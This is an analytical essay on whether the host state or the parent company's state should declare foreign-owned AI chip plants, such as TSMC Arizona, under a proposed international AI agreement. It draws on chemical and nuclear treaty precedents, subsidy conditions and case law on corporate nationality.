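# Which state declares a foreign-owned chip plant: territorial and ownership-based duties under an AI agreement

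## Background: the overseas plants and what a declaration is

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal report to an international body of the sites, capacity or output that an agreement covers. It usually comes early, because inspectors need a list to compare with what they find. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 handed over inventories of their capital ships, with tonnages. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 plants for making chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both as precedents for a draft treaty on AI. Under the draft, governments would report where they keep large clusters of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, and an international body would oversee the plants that make the chips.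 As of early October 2026, no agreement in force obliges states to declare AI chip plants, and none is publicly known to be under negotiation.

Many chip companies build plants abroad, and either the host government or the company's home government could plausibly declare such a plant. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors on contract, runs a plant in Phoenix, Arizona. Samsung, of South Korea, makes memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an. Micron, an American company, makes memory in Taichung, Taiwan. The question did not arise for battleships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, because each navy sailed its ships under its own flag.

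A plant's host state is the state on whose territory it stands. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of control over its operator, and its parent state is the state where that company is based. The nationality of shareholders doesn't affect this, so TSMC counts as Taiwanese even though foreign investors hold most of its stock. A territorial rule requires the host state to declare the plant, and an ownership rule requires the parent state to do so. For TSMC's plant in Phoenix, the United States would file the declaration under a territorial rule and Taiwan would file it under an ownership rule. The reverse is true of the plant in Taichung owned by Micron, a US company. Both examples assume that Taiwan takes part in the agreement, which is uncertain because of its unusual standing in treaties.

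Treaties also use the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to cover places where a state has legal authority or actual command, which can include places outside its territory. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, extends inspection to a state's peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". Any rule about who declares applies only to the states bound by the agreement, which are called its parties.

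### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 is a single package that holds a large processor and several stacks of memory. Different companies make the parts, often in different countries.

Nvidia designs processors but owns no chip plants. It sends its designs to TSMC, which builds the circuits on 300-millimetre silicon discs, called wafers, in a plant known as a fab. The fab's machines lay down a thin film, project a circuit pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern away, and repeat the cycle for months until the transistors and their wiring are complete. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. The industry names each generation of the process by a length in nanometres (4 nm, 3 nm). These figures no longer measure any particular part of the transistor, but a lower figure means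 a newer process that packs transistors more closely. The fab's customer receives a wafer of identical processors, which a saw cuts into single pieces called dies.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other fabs. Its makers thin ordinary-looking memory dies, pierce them with thousands of vertical connections and stack them eight, twelve or more high. The stack sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than separate memory chips could. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three producers worldwide: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron.

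An advanced packaging plant mounts the processor die and the HBM stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, so that they work as one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, dominates, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Testing happens on the wafer, to find the bad dies, and again after packaging. The packages are then assembled onto boards and into servers. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would monitor this chain of HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging, and assembly.

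Few plants can do the hard steps in making AI chips. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent and think that only two or three plants run the 5 nm process family that TSMC uses for most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of facilities for cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. The two counts probably differ because the first covers a single process family and the second covers everything near the frontier. Either way, the list of sites would be short. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, given the size and complexity such a plant needs.

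The AI chip supply chain crosses borders at almost every step. When TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, in October 2025, its dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and the memory packaged with them would come from another plant. A state that reports AI chips as "made here" therefore has to specify which production step it means.

### What a declaration would list

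The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each party to submit a register of chips already in use within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location of each cluster, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where they exist, and how the chips are connected. There is no matching form for plants. A useful one would need to give at least the site, owner, process, capacity and output.

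The site and process are nearly public knowledge, because chipmakers announce new fabs years ahead and advertise the process each will run. The owner is also public for the large firms, but a declaration would have to name the operating company as well as the parent, because the operating company holds the records. Companies guard the last two items, and outsiders mostly don't have them.

Capacity is how much a plant could make, which for a fab means wafers started per month. Output is how much it did make, of what. The step from one to the other takes some arithmetic. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

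dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second takes off the partial dies around the rim. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer yields about 87 − 23, or roughly 63, before the tester throws out the faulty ones. A fab that started 20,000 wafers a month and made nothing else would turn out some 1.26 million candidates a month.

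A fab is unlikely to make only AI chips, though. TSMC's Arizona plant, for example, makes phone processors for Apple on the same lines. Capacity alone therefore gives an analyst only an upper limit on the number of AI chips, which can be far above the true number. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate this limit themselves from a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines. They could then catch an absurdly low capacity figure, but someone would still have to check the plant's order book to find out how it divided its wafers between phones and data centres last quarter.

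The output figure matters most if an agreement caps production. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no party could stockpile them and then withdraw from the agreement. Applying a cap requires a world total, so the states' declarations together must count all output once, with none repeated or left out.

A declaration also defines what counts as cheating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. It could declare its chipmaking machines honestly but under-report what they produce, in which case inspectors would want instruments on the machines, records of the materials the fab buys, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the fab. It could hide extra machines inside a declared fab, which inspectors would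 look for by checking the building against its declared design. Or it could run an undeclared fab. To find one, Baker relies on satellites and other national intelligence, equipment suppliers' sales records, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Most of these checks compare what inspectors observe with what the state declared, so a plant's absence from the list is a violation only if some state had a duty to declare it.

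### What the published proposals say about who declares

Scher and colleagues come closest to treaty language, with a full draft dated November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run verification. Article V, which covers chips in use, requires each party to make sure that every "covered chip cluster" within its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. A covered cluster is any connected set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The draft also clearly makes each party responsible for filing the register described above.

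Under Article VI, the technical body, rather than the parties, "will coordinate monitoring of AI chip production facilities", including plants "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips". The technical body presumably makes that determination, but the article gives it no register to start from, and no party has to list its fabs or name their owners. The sanction is nonetheless strong, because if monitoring proves infeasible at a plant, AI chip production there has to stop until the technical body is satisfied. The draft leaves the definition of a production facility and the methods for monitoring one to an annex that does not yet exist.

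Someone drafting that annex would find support for both rules in the other articles. Article I allows only parties to "own or operate" the relevant manufacturing capabilities, and the word "own" supports an ownership rule. Article XV requires a withdrawing state to remove chipmaking equipment from its territory, which supports a territorial rule. Article IV requires each party to report large training runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, which could support either rule when a company has its headquarters in one state and its computers in another.

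Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and compare its annexes to nuclear practice, where separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the details of inspection. This is a fair defence, but the question of which state must report is harder to leave to an annex than inspection methods are. The nuclear treaty settled in its own text how far a state's duty reaches, with the phrase about control anywhere.

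Baker's 2023 paper imagines an agreement in which each state party notifies an international organisation of the existence, location and specifications of cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them". This duty covers equipment inside fabs, but it has no stated geographic limit. A neighbouring duty in the same list, to make sure that chips have certain design features, applies to chips "in the state's territory". Read literally, the notification duty would require every party to report every such machine in the world, so Baker must mean something narrower. Territory is the most likely limit, given the clause next to it, but this is a guess about a hypothetical treaty that Baker expressly does not put forward as a policy suggestion.

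*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers of high-performance chips register their facilities directly with an international technical body and report production volumes, specifications and sales. Inspectors would check the entries against fab logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. TSMC would report its Arizona fab itself, so it wouldn't matter whether the United States or Taiwan would otherwise have declared it. Enforcement would still depend on states, since an international body cannot fine TSMC or search its offices unless some state gives it the power. The same proposal also has countries or blocs (its examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) allocate production quotas to their "domestic manufacturers". TSMC's Arizona fab could count as a domestic manufacturer of the United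 States, because it is located there, or of Taiwan, because its owner is based there. Both governments might give it a quota, or neither might because each expects the other to do so.

Other proposals describe what inspectors could do but leave open who must give them information. Scher and Thiergart have countries self-report "their data centers", and for chips they expect "the registration of key production facilities", but they do not say who would register them. Wasil and colleagues describe fab inspections that would establish the number and type of chips made, but do not say which government would tell the inspectors where to go. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance, inspection and verified shutdown of fabs among the measures that a halt to AI development might need, but does not tie any of them to a particular state. Baker, Kulp and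 colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "declared" differently, for what a user of large-scale computing reports about its own models, data and code. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a Secure Chips Agreement in which allied states share some aggregated information on data centres and cloud jobs "in their jurisdiction". This is close to a territorial rule, but the wording does not cover the plants that make the chips.

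Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight proposals and sort their measures into a common list. Six of the eight include some tracking of chip production, and three include inspections of fabs. They cover only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which include the choice of declaring state.

The choice of which state declares a plant matters because capacity and output figures are in company records, and somebody with legal power over the company has to obtain them. A technical body could use press releases to list the world's few advanced plants, but not to find these figures. Inspections also depend on a state's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues class fab inspections among the methods that work only if the state concerned lets inspectors in, and the host state controls entry to the plant. Control over the records may lie elsewhere. The host state therefore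 has an obvious practical advantage in providing access, but it is an open question which state is better placed to obtain the records.

### Ten plants

The table lists ten plants whose host and parent states differ. TSMC announced the ownership shares for Dresden in August 2023. In February 2024 it gave the shares that Kumamoto's owners would hold after financing a second fab there. Parent companies wholly own the other eight plants through subsidiaries.

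| Plant | Host | Parent | Operating company and shares | Product and process | Status in late 2026, or company plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | United States | Taiwan | TSMC Arizona; TSMC 100% | Logic, 4 nm; 3 nm and below in later fabs | First fab in production since late 2024; others under construction |
| TSMC Kumamoto | Japan | Taiwan | JASM; TSMC about 86.5%, Sony 6%, Denso 5.5%, Toyota 2% | Logic, 40 to 12 nm; 3 nm in second fab | First fab in production; second due in 2028 |
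| TSMC Dresden | Germany | Taiwan | ESMC; TSMC 70%, Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Logic, 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Under construction; production due by end of 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor (Texas) | United States | South Korea | Samsung Austin Semiconductor; Samsung 100% | Logic, 2 nm | Start-up phase; volume production due 2026–27 |
| Micron, HBM lines in Taiwan | Taiwan | United States | Micron's Taiwanese subsidiaries; Micron 100% | Memory (DRAM) and HBM | In production |
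| Micron, HBM lines in Japan (Hiroshima) | Japan | United States | Micron Memory Japan; Micron 100% | DRAM, including dies for HBM | In production; dedicated HBM building due about 2028 |
| SK Hynix Indiana | United States | South Korea | US subsidiary; SK Hynix 100% | HBM stacking and packaging | Early construction; production due in second half of 2028 |
| Samsung Xi'an | China | South Korea | Samsung (China) Semiconductor; Samsung 100% | Flash storage (NAND) | In production |
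| SK Hynix Wuxi | China | South Korea | SK Hynix Semiconductor (China); SK Hynix 100% | Conventional DRAM | In production |
| SK Hynix Dalian | China | South Korea | SK Hynix Semiconductor (Dalian); SK Hynix 100% | Flash storage (NAND) | In production; SK Hynix completed purchase from Intel in 2025 |

In eight rows, the parent state follows from the ownership column. Kumamoto and Dresden are joint ventures, so their parent state depends on how an agreement tests for control, though TSMC holds a large majority in both.

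A declaration of AI chip production would clearly cover five of the ten plants. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes processors for AI accelerators, and Samsung's plant in Taylor has a contract to make AI processors for Tesla. Both Micron sites contribute to HBM, and Scher and colleagues include HBM fabrication in their list of monitored steps. The list also includes packaging, which brings in the SK Hynix plant in Indiana, though that plant will have no wafers to count. An agreement would still have to say when the duty to declare begins. If it begins with the first shipment, no state would declare the Indiana plant before 2028. If it begins with construction, inspectors can look at the building while the walls are open, which the IAEA values at nuclear plants.

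Even in the clear cases, it is uncertain how much of a plant's capacity should be declared. The same memory fab can make DRAM wafers for phones, servers and HBM, and the HBM share changes with prices. Micron could declare a whole site in Hiroshima or only the wafers used for HBM, and the two capacity figures would be very different.

Whether the other five must be declared depends on definitions. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and the plant in Dresden run older processes, mainly for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. Nobody would build a frontier accelerator there in 2026. But the draft by Scher and colleagues covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips, and TSMC used its 12 nm process in 2017 to make Nvidia's V100, the leading AI accelerator of its day. By the draft's measure, 127 V100s would exceed the computing power of 16 H100s and so form a covered cluster. Measured by memory, 41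 of the 32-gigabyte version would be enough. A party would have to list a data centre holding that many in its register, so it would be odd to omit a plant that could make more of them. But a declaration that included every 12 nm fab would be much longer and would consist mostly of makers of car parts. Kumamoto's second fab, where 3 nm production is planned for 2028, will raise no such doubt, and it will share a site and an operating company with the first.

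The three plants in China make conventional memory. Wuxi is the most borderline case because it makes DRAM, the memory used in HBM, although HBM also requires differently designed dies and a stacking line. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines an "advanced computer chip" as any chip made on a process of 28 nm or better, which includes modern DRAM, but an "AI chip" must be designed primarily for AI. Wuxi's output would therefore count as advanced computer chips but not as AI chips. Xi'an and Dalian make flash, which keeps data when the power is off and is used in drives rather than accelerators. The 28 nm threshold is hard to apply to flash because manufacturers describe their processes by the number of stacked layers. The draft also defines "AI hardware" as all the computer hardware for training and running AI, which could include flash because AI servers contain many flash drives. The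 missing annex would need to settle whether "relevant hardware" in Article VI is that broad. Flash's classification could also change, since SK Hynix is working with the American firm SanDisk on a stacked form that would sit beside AI processors much as HBM does. The United States also has information about these plants because it licenses equipment for them.

These definitions determine how much each government has to report. The United States hosts three of the ten plants, all foreign-owned and clearly covered. China also hosts three, but under a narrow definition it would report none of them, although it would still have to declare its own companies' fabs. The number also depends on whether the rule is based on territory or ownership. South Korea hosts none of the ten, so it would declare none under a territorial rule, but up to five under an ownership rule, more than any other government.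 China would declare up to three of the ten under a territorial rule and none under an ownership rule.

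## Declaration by the state where the plant stands

A treaty binds governments rather than companies. Before the United States could declare TSMC's plant in Phoenix under a territorial rule, Congress would therefore have to pass a law requiring TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that runs the plant, to keep records and report from them. A national authority, the government office that handles a treaty's obligations at home, would check the figures and file them with the international body. The body's inspectors would then visit the plant, with US consent, and compare it with the filing.

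The United States already handles chemical plants this way. Plants on US soil that handle more than set amounts of listed substances report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, and the State Department files the national declaration. The same regulations apply to a German company's plant in Texas as to an American one. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the government can ask a court for a warrant, so inspectors need the government's consent but not necessarily the company's.

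No US law yet requires a chip plant to report its output for a purpose like this, though BIS would be the obvious office to collect the figures. The office would also have to check them. Under India's chemical weapons bill, the national authority checks declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, coordinates inspections and protects confidential information, according to the bill's explanatory statement as reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The bill also requires companies to register, so that the authority knows whom to ask. A chip authority would have only a handful of plants to find, but it would need staff who could tell whether a fab's figures were plausible.

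### The scope words in two treaties

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, governs the ordinary chemical industry. Each party must open listed chemicals and related facilities to verification if they are "located on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The party must make an initial declaration within 30 days after the convention enters into force for it, and another every year.

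Under this wording, the duty depends on where the plant is, whatever the owner's nationality. The words "jurisdiction or control" most naturally add places such as an overseas military base, and probably not a private company's foreign subsidiary. Article I also obliges a state to destroy any chemical weapons plant "it owns or possesses", in the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. But the owner there is the state itself, so the same words in an AI agreement wouldn't make Taiwan responsible for TSMC's overseas fab.

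The convention requires more detail about more dangerous chemicals. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) lists what each plant site reports. For the middle category, Schedule 2, the thresholds run from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. A site above the threshold reports its owner, location, production capacity, the amounts it processed or consumed, and its sales and transfers. It also reports the destination and the final product type "if known". For Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, a site making over 30 tonnes a year reports only its name, location and main activities.

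The Schedule 2 form is close to what a declaration of TSMC Arizona would need. However, it asks for the final product only "if known", which would be a problem because the final product separates an AI processor from a phone processor. The tiers could also help with plants that may or may not be covered. A frontier fab could file the full form, while Dresden and the first Kumamoto fab could file just a name, a location and a line about what they make.

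The nuclear clause is broader. The IAEA uses a model text, INFCIRC/153, to negotiate safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. In the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a state accepts safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The IAEA explains that this replaced an older practice of making separate arrangements for particular facilities.

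The word "anywhere" could cover a plant abroad that the state runs. Whether it could make Taiwan responsible for the Phoenix plant depends on what "control" means. Taiwan's government doesn't direct the plant's work, and a company's nationality is not state control. Still, an AI agreement that borrowed the phrase without defining it would let both governments claim the plant, or let each say the other was responsible for it.

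The model agreement also covers practical matters that an AI agreement would have to address. The state runs its own accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results with independent measurements. If the state objects to an inspector, the IAEA proposes another, and its board can consider repeated refusals. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises without taking a copy to Vienna. TSMC would probably insist on a similar rule, since the layout and settings of its machines are among its most valuable secrets.

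### Urenco's plant in New Mexico

The closest existing parallel to TSMC Arizona is a uranium enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico. Urenco, a Dutch, German and British consortium, owns the plant, and Urenco USA lists an American company, Louisiana Energy Services, as its operator. According to Power Magazine, the plant supplies roughly a third of US demand for enrichment.

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept safeguards, but it volunteered for them. Its safeguards agreement (text hosted by FAS) covers nuclear material "in all facilities within the United States", except those with direct national security significance. This rule is purely territorial, with no provision for control abroad.

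The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant, already receives the records that a declaration would draw on. The operator reports its inventory to the NRC every year, most recently in Louisiana Energy Services' *Annual Special Nuclear Material (SNM) and Source Material (SM) Physical Inventory Report* (2025). NRC staff also check the plant's accounting on site. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Program Inspection Report 07003103/2026401* (2026) describes one such check in June 2026.

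US reporting to the IAEA builds on this domestic system. The US government keeps a list of plants that the IAEA may choose to safeguard, and the 2018 edition of the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* includes Eunice. The NRC has to collect design information from listed licensees on an IAEA form. For an enrichment plant, the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2020) estimates that each response takes 360 hours of work. BIS runs the national database for a wider set of reports under a later agreement, the Additional Protocol, and the Department of Commerce's *Report Handbook for Locations* directs even NRC-regulated companies to send those reports to BIS. The British, German and Dutch governments have no role in any of these steps.

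The IAEA doesn't receive accounts from every plant on the list. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020, counts more than 250 licensed facilities that have been on the list at some point. At that time, the IAEA had selected only four to submit accounting data, and had inspected twelve since 1980. The NRC doesn't name the four, so the document doesn't show whether Eunice is one of them. Eunice is therefore good evidence that foreign ownership doesn't change the reporting route, but weaker evidence about how thoroughly anyone checks the reports. An AI agreement that needs a complete world total couldn't sample plants in this way. It also couldn't easily allow the security exclusion, since a host might use it for any fab that also made military chips.

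The parent company still had a say in safeguards at the plant. The evidence is an imperfect source, a repost of a leaked cable sent from the US mission in Vienna in December 2009. It describes a meeting that June at which IAEA and US officials discussed possible safeguards at Eunice with Urenco. Urenco's safeguards director, who came from Capenhurst in England, warned that monitors sensitive enough to detect diversion might reveal classified data about the centrifuges. He was unsure whether Urenco would share its mass spectrometry results, which show how far the plant has enriched its uranium, and he wanted daily operating data to stay on site. When the IAEA asked for design information, he suggested using that of a Urenco plant in the Netherlands.

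He also complained that Urenco was the only one of four international suppliers under IAEA safeguards, and worried about delays to the plant's opening. He rejected nothing outright, and according to the cable, Urenco was generally supportive. But the United States still negotiated with the owner over technical data, even though it had full legal authority over the site. TSMC would have at least as much to protect at its Phoenix plant.

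### What the plant knows and what head office knows

The table shows where information about a foreign-owned fab is usually held and how the host state might get it without going through the parent company.

| Information | Usual holder | The host's other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and finished wafers | Plant | Inspectors' counts; instruments on the line |
| Installed tools | Plant | Site visits; import records |
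| Power, water and gas use | Plant | Utilities and gas suppliers |
| Shipments | Plant | Customs filings |
| Customer's identity | Parent or its sales subsidiary | Customers based in the host state |
| Final use of a die | Customer, and partly the parent | The chip's designer; die size and layout |
| Allocation of orders between plants | Parent | Few, apart from customers |
| Place of packaging | Parent or customer | Customs filings, for the first destination only |

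TSMC does not publish which of its systems a manager in Phoenix can access, so this division is partly an inference. TSMC's corporate structure supports the inference, since a separate subsidiary in San Jose, TSMC North America, handles sales in the region. So does the Schedule 2 form, because the words "if known" make sense only if plants often don't know what becomes of their products.

A fab's staff know a good deal about each product, because every design needs its own photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and the plant has to schedule wafers by design. But the production system can identify a design by an internal code, and an engineer can run the wafers without knowing who ordered them or what they are for.

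An inspector could use die size to choose which orders to ask about, though someone would still have to answer the questions. By the standard approximation, a 300 mm wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, but only about 63 dies the size of the H100's. TSMC Arizona could therefore report wafers by product code and die area, and the inspector could pick out codes to ask about without learning any customer's name. The method would miss some AI chips and wrongly flag some chips made for other uses. AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator from 2023, does its computing on eight dies that are each not much larger than a phone processor, while a very large die might go into a network switch.

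### What hosts already obtain

Governments that subsidise a foreign-owned fab already receive part of what a declaration would contain. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department finalised a CHIPS Act award to TSMC Arizona of up to $6.6 billion in grants, which it pays as the company reaches agreed milestones. The department had asked applicants for detailed financial models, including wafer capacity, utilisation, expected yields and prices. An official could estimate output quite well from those figures.

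The CHIPS Act also requires grant recipients to tell the department, for ten years, about significant expansions of chipmaking that they or their corporate affiliates plan in China and a few other countries. The United States thus learns about some of TSMC's plans abroad because it hosts and subsidises a TSMC plant. But these duties are conditions of a grant. They expire, they don't bind a company that declines the money, and they don't guarantee that the government may pass the data to an international body.

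Japan's government approved a plan for the first Kumamoto fab that named the processes and a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, and offered up to 476 billion yen in return. The operator has to keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when supplies are tight. For Dresden, the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid in August 2024 and published an expected capacity of 480,000 wafers a year. The operator must share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and accept priority orders in a supply crisis. Germany can presumably see the plant's accounts, because the profits have to be calculated before they can be shared. None of the published conditions in the three countries requires the operator to keep reporting whose chips the plant makes.

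The trade terms that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 tie tariff relief to planned capacity. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned amount without paying the national security tariff on chips. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times. If a company planned 20,000 wafers a month, and if customs officials measured capacity in wafers, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

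US officials will need a capacity figure for each plant to apply those terms, and they will have reason to check it because a company gains by overstating it. Under a cap on AI chips, a company would gain by understating its capacity, so the two figures TSMC would give the US government for the same plant would be a useful check on each other. But the January announcement didn't define the unit of capacity, and a tariff office may well accept one that is useless for counting AI processors.

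### The Commerce Department's request of 2021

The best evidence about what foreign chipmakers will withhold comes from the chip shortage. In September 2021, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked producers which chips they made and on which processes, how much stock they held, and how long orders took. It also asked where they fabricated and packaged their most backlogged products, who the top three customers for each were, and how they shared out supply when demand exceeded capacity. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies did not cooperate.

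TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all replied. TSMC said its answer contained no customer-specific data. Korean media reported at the time that Samsung and SK Hynix had also left out customers' names and grouped some information by broad use, such as computers or cars. The companies were more willing to disclose capacity and production than their order books, which an inspector would need most.

The answers were still useful for the department's purpose. In January 2022, it reported on more than 150 responses and found, by asking chip buyers, that their median stock had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to under 5 in 2021. A host state that needs to know what a foreign-owned fab is making can likewise ask the fab's customers, if it has legal power over them.

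Contracts with customers were a more direct reason for the missing names than South Korea's secrecy law. The Industrial Technology Protection Act requires a company to obtain government approval before it exports a designated "national core technology" that it developed with state research funds, and to notify the government in other cases. The list of designated technologies includes advanced memory processes, but a customer's name isn't a technology. The act would matter more if a declaration had to include process details. The act also gave Seoul a reason to be involved, and South Korea's trade minister raised the request with his American counterpart.

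Taiwan's main statute in 2021 was the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes unauthorised disclosure, more severely when the secret is for use abroad. Taiwan tightened the rules in 2022 by amending its National Security Act, which now provides for up to 12 years in prison for passing trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to foreign powers. The list of these technologies that the government issued in December 2023 includes chipmaking at 14 nm and below, a range that includes the 4 nm process used at TSMC's first Arizona fab.

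These Taiwanese laws punish people who disclose secrets without authority, so TSMC's management could presumably choose to give its own data to the US government. An engineer in Phoenix who downloaded the data from Taiwan and handed it over without permission would run a serious risk of punishment. The host state can order the local subsidiary to report, but the subsidiary's staff may have to ask head office first. If Taiwan and South Korea joined an AI agreement, they could remove this obstacle by exempting declarations from their secrecy laws.

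The 2021 case is an imperfect test of a territorial rule. TSMC had only begun building in Arizona that year, so the United States made its request mainly as a large market for chips, and it never compelled companies to answer. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand industrial information from companies within US jurisdiction, and a law implementing an AI agreement could be more specific. Companies withheld names when disclosure was voluntary, but they could probably withhold less under a statute with penalties.

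### Whether the host can manage without the parent

The United States could complete most of a declaration for TSMC Arizona on its own. It could establish the plant's location, owner, process, capacity and total wafer output from the plant's records, and inspectors could check them against tools, power use and shipments. If an agreement needs only a list of sites and an upper limit on what each could make, the territorial rule works without Taiwan's help.

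Counting AI chips is harder, but the United States is unusually well placed to do it as a host. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are American companies, and TSMC's regional sales office is in California. BIS could ask all of them what was ordered from Phoenix and compare the answers with the plant's product codes. Other hosts would have less complete information. Taiwan has no such power over Nvidia, but much of the HBM that Micron makes there should end up on TSMC's packaging lines, where Taiwanese officials could count it. Germany could question Bosch and Infineon about Dresden, since both are part-owners and likely customers, but it could not require a designer in California to disclose its orders.

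Even the United States would lack some figures. When the Phoenix plant sends processor wafers to Taiwan for packaging, the customs filing shows where they went and roughly how many, but not how many dies survived testing and packaging. The United States could declare about 63 candidate processors per wafer, but it would need figures from Taiwan to declare how many became working accelerators. The plant also couldn't reliably report its planned activity 60 days before the year begins, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of Schedule 2 sites, if head office can move an order to a fab in Taiwan in March.

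Even if the host can find out what a plant makes, other governments may have reason to doubt the host's declaration. Under a purely territorial rule, the United States would write the reporting law, collect the figures and control the inspectors' access to the plant. If the United States wanted to hide AI chips made in Phoenix, the most useful independent record would be the one at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, but the rule would give no other party a right to see it.

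## Declaration by the state where the owner is based

Under an ownership rule, TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu would supply the figures for its Phoenix plant. Taiwan would first identify the company that controls the plant. TSMC Arizona runs it, TSMC owns all of TSMC Arizona, and nobody holds a controlling stake in TSMC, so the controlling company is TSMC. If the agreement's test makes TSMC a Taiwanese company, Taiwan would then need a law requiring TSMC to report its plants abroad as well as those at home. TSMC would send the figures to a Taiwanese national authority, which would file them with the international body.

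Companies already do part of this work. A listed parent publishes consolidated accounts, which combine the figures of every subsidiary it controls, and outside auditors check them. TSMC's accounts cover the companies behind the Phoenix, Kumamoto and Dresden plants, so an official in Taipei could use them to draw up a first list of sites. Large multinationals also report revenue and tax country by country to their home tax office.

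Wafer counts and order books aren't in the accounts, but head office needs them to run the business, and they include the customer details that are hardest for a host state to get. If TSMC moved an order from Phoenix to a fab in Taiwan, Taiwan would see the order leave one plant and arrive at the other, while the United States would see only that Phoenix had started fewer wafers than expected.

### Which state a company belongs to

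The rule depends on a test that assigns each company to one state. The traditional test in international law is place of incorporation, meaning the state under whose law the company was formed. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's February 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*.

Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who by Belgium's account held about 88 per cent of the shares. The International Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that any right to claim for harm to the company belonged to Canada, because the company existed under Canadian law and had its registered office there. Canada had stopped pursuing the case years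 earlier, but the International Court held that this did not transfer the right to Belgium.

The judges mentioned other ties to Canada, such as the company's accounts, share register and board meetings, but found that no single test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. They also feared that letting shareholders' states sue would lead several governments to bring competing claims, since the shares of international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. The case decided who may claim on a company's behalf, not who must report on it, but it still gives treaty drafters a default test of a company's nationality and a good reason to leave shareholders' nationality out of it.

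TSMC and Samsung show why shareholders' nationality would fail as a test here too. Foreigners hold roughly 70 per cent of TSMC's stock, but they include pension funds, index funds and private investors in many countries. Many of them own certificates traded in New York, and a depositary bank is the registered holder of the underlying shares. Taiwan's National Development Fund, a government body and one of the largest shareholders, has only about 6 per cent. At Samsung Electronics, the foreign share of the common stock has moved above and below 50 per cent in recent years. If nationality followed the majority of shares, the state responsible for declaring Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, could change after a few weeks of trading. The shareholders' governments would also be unable to get the necessary data from them, because an index fund has no access to wafer counts.

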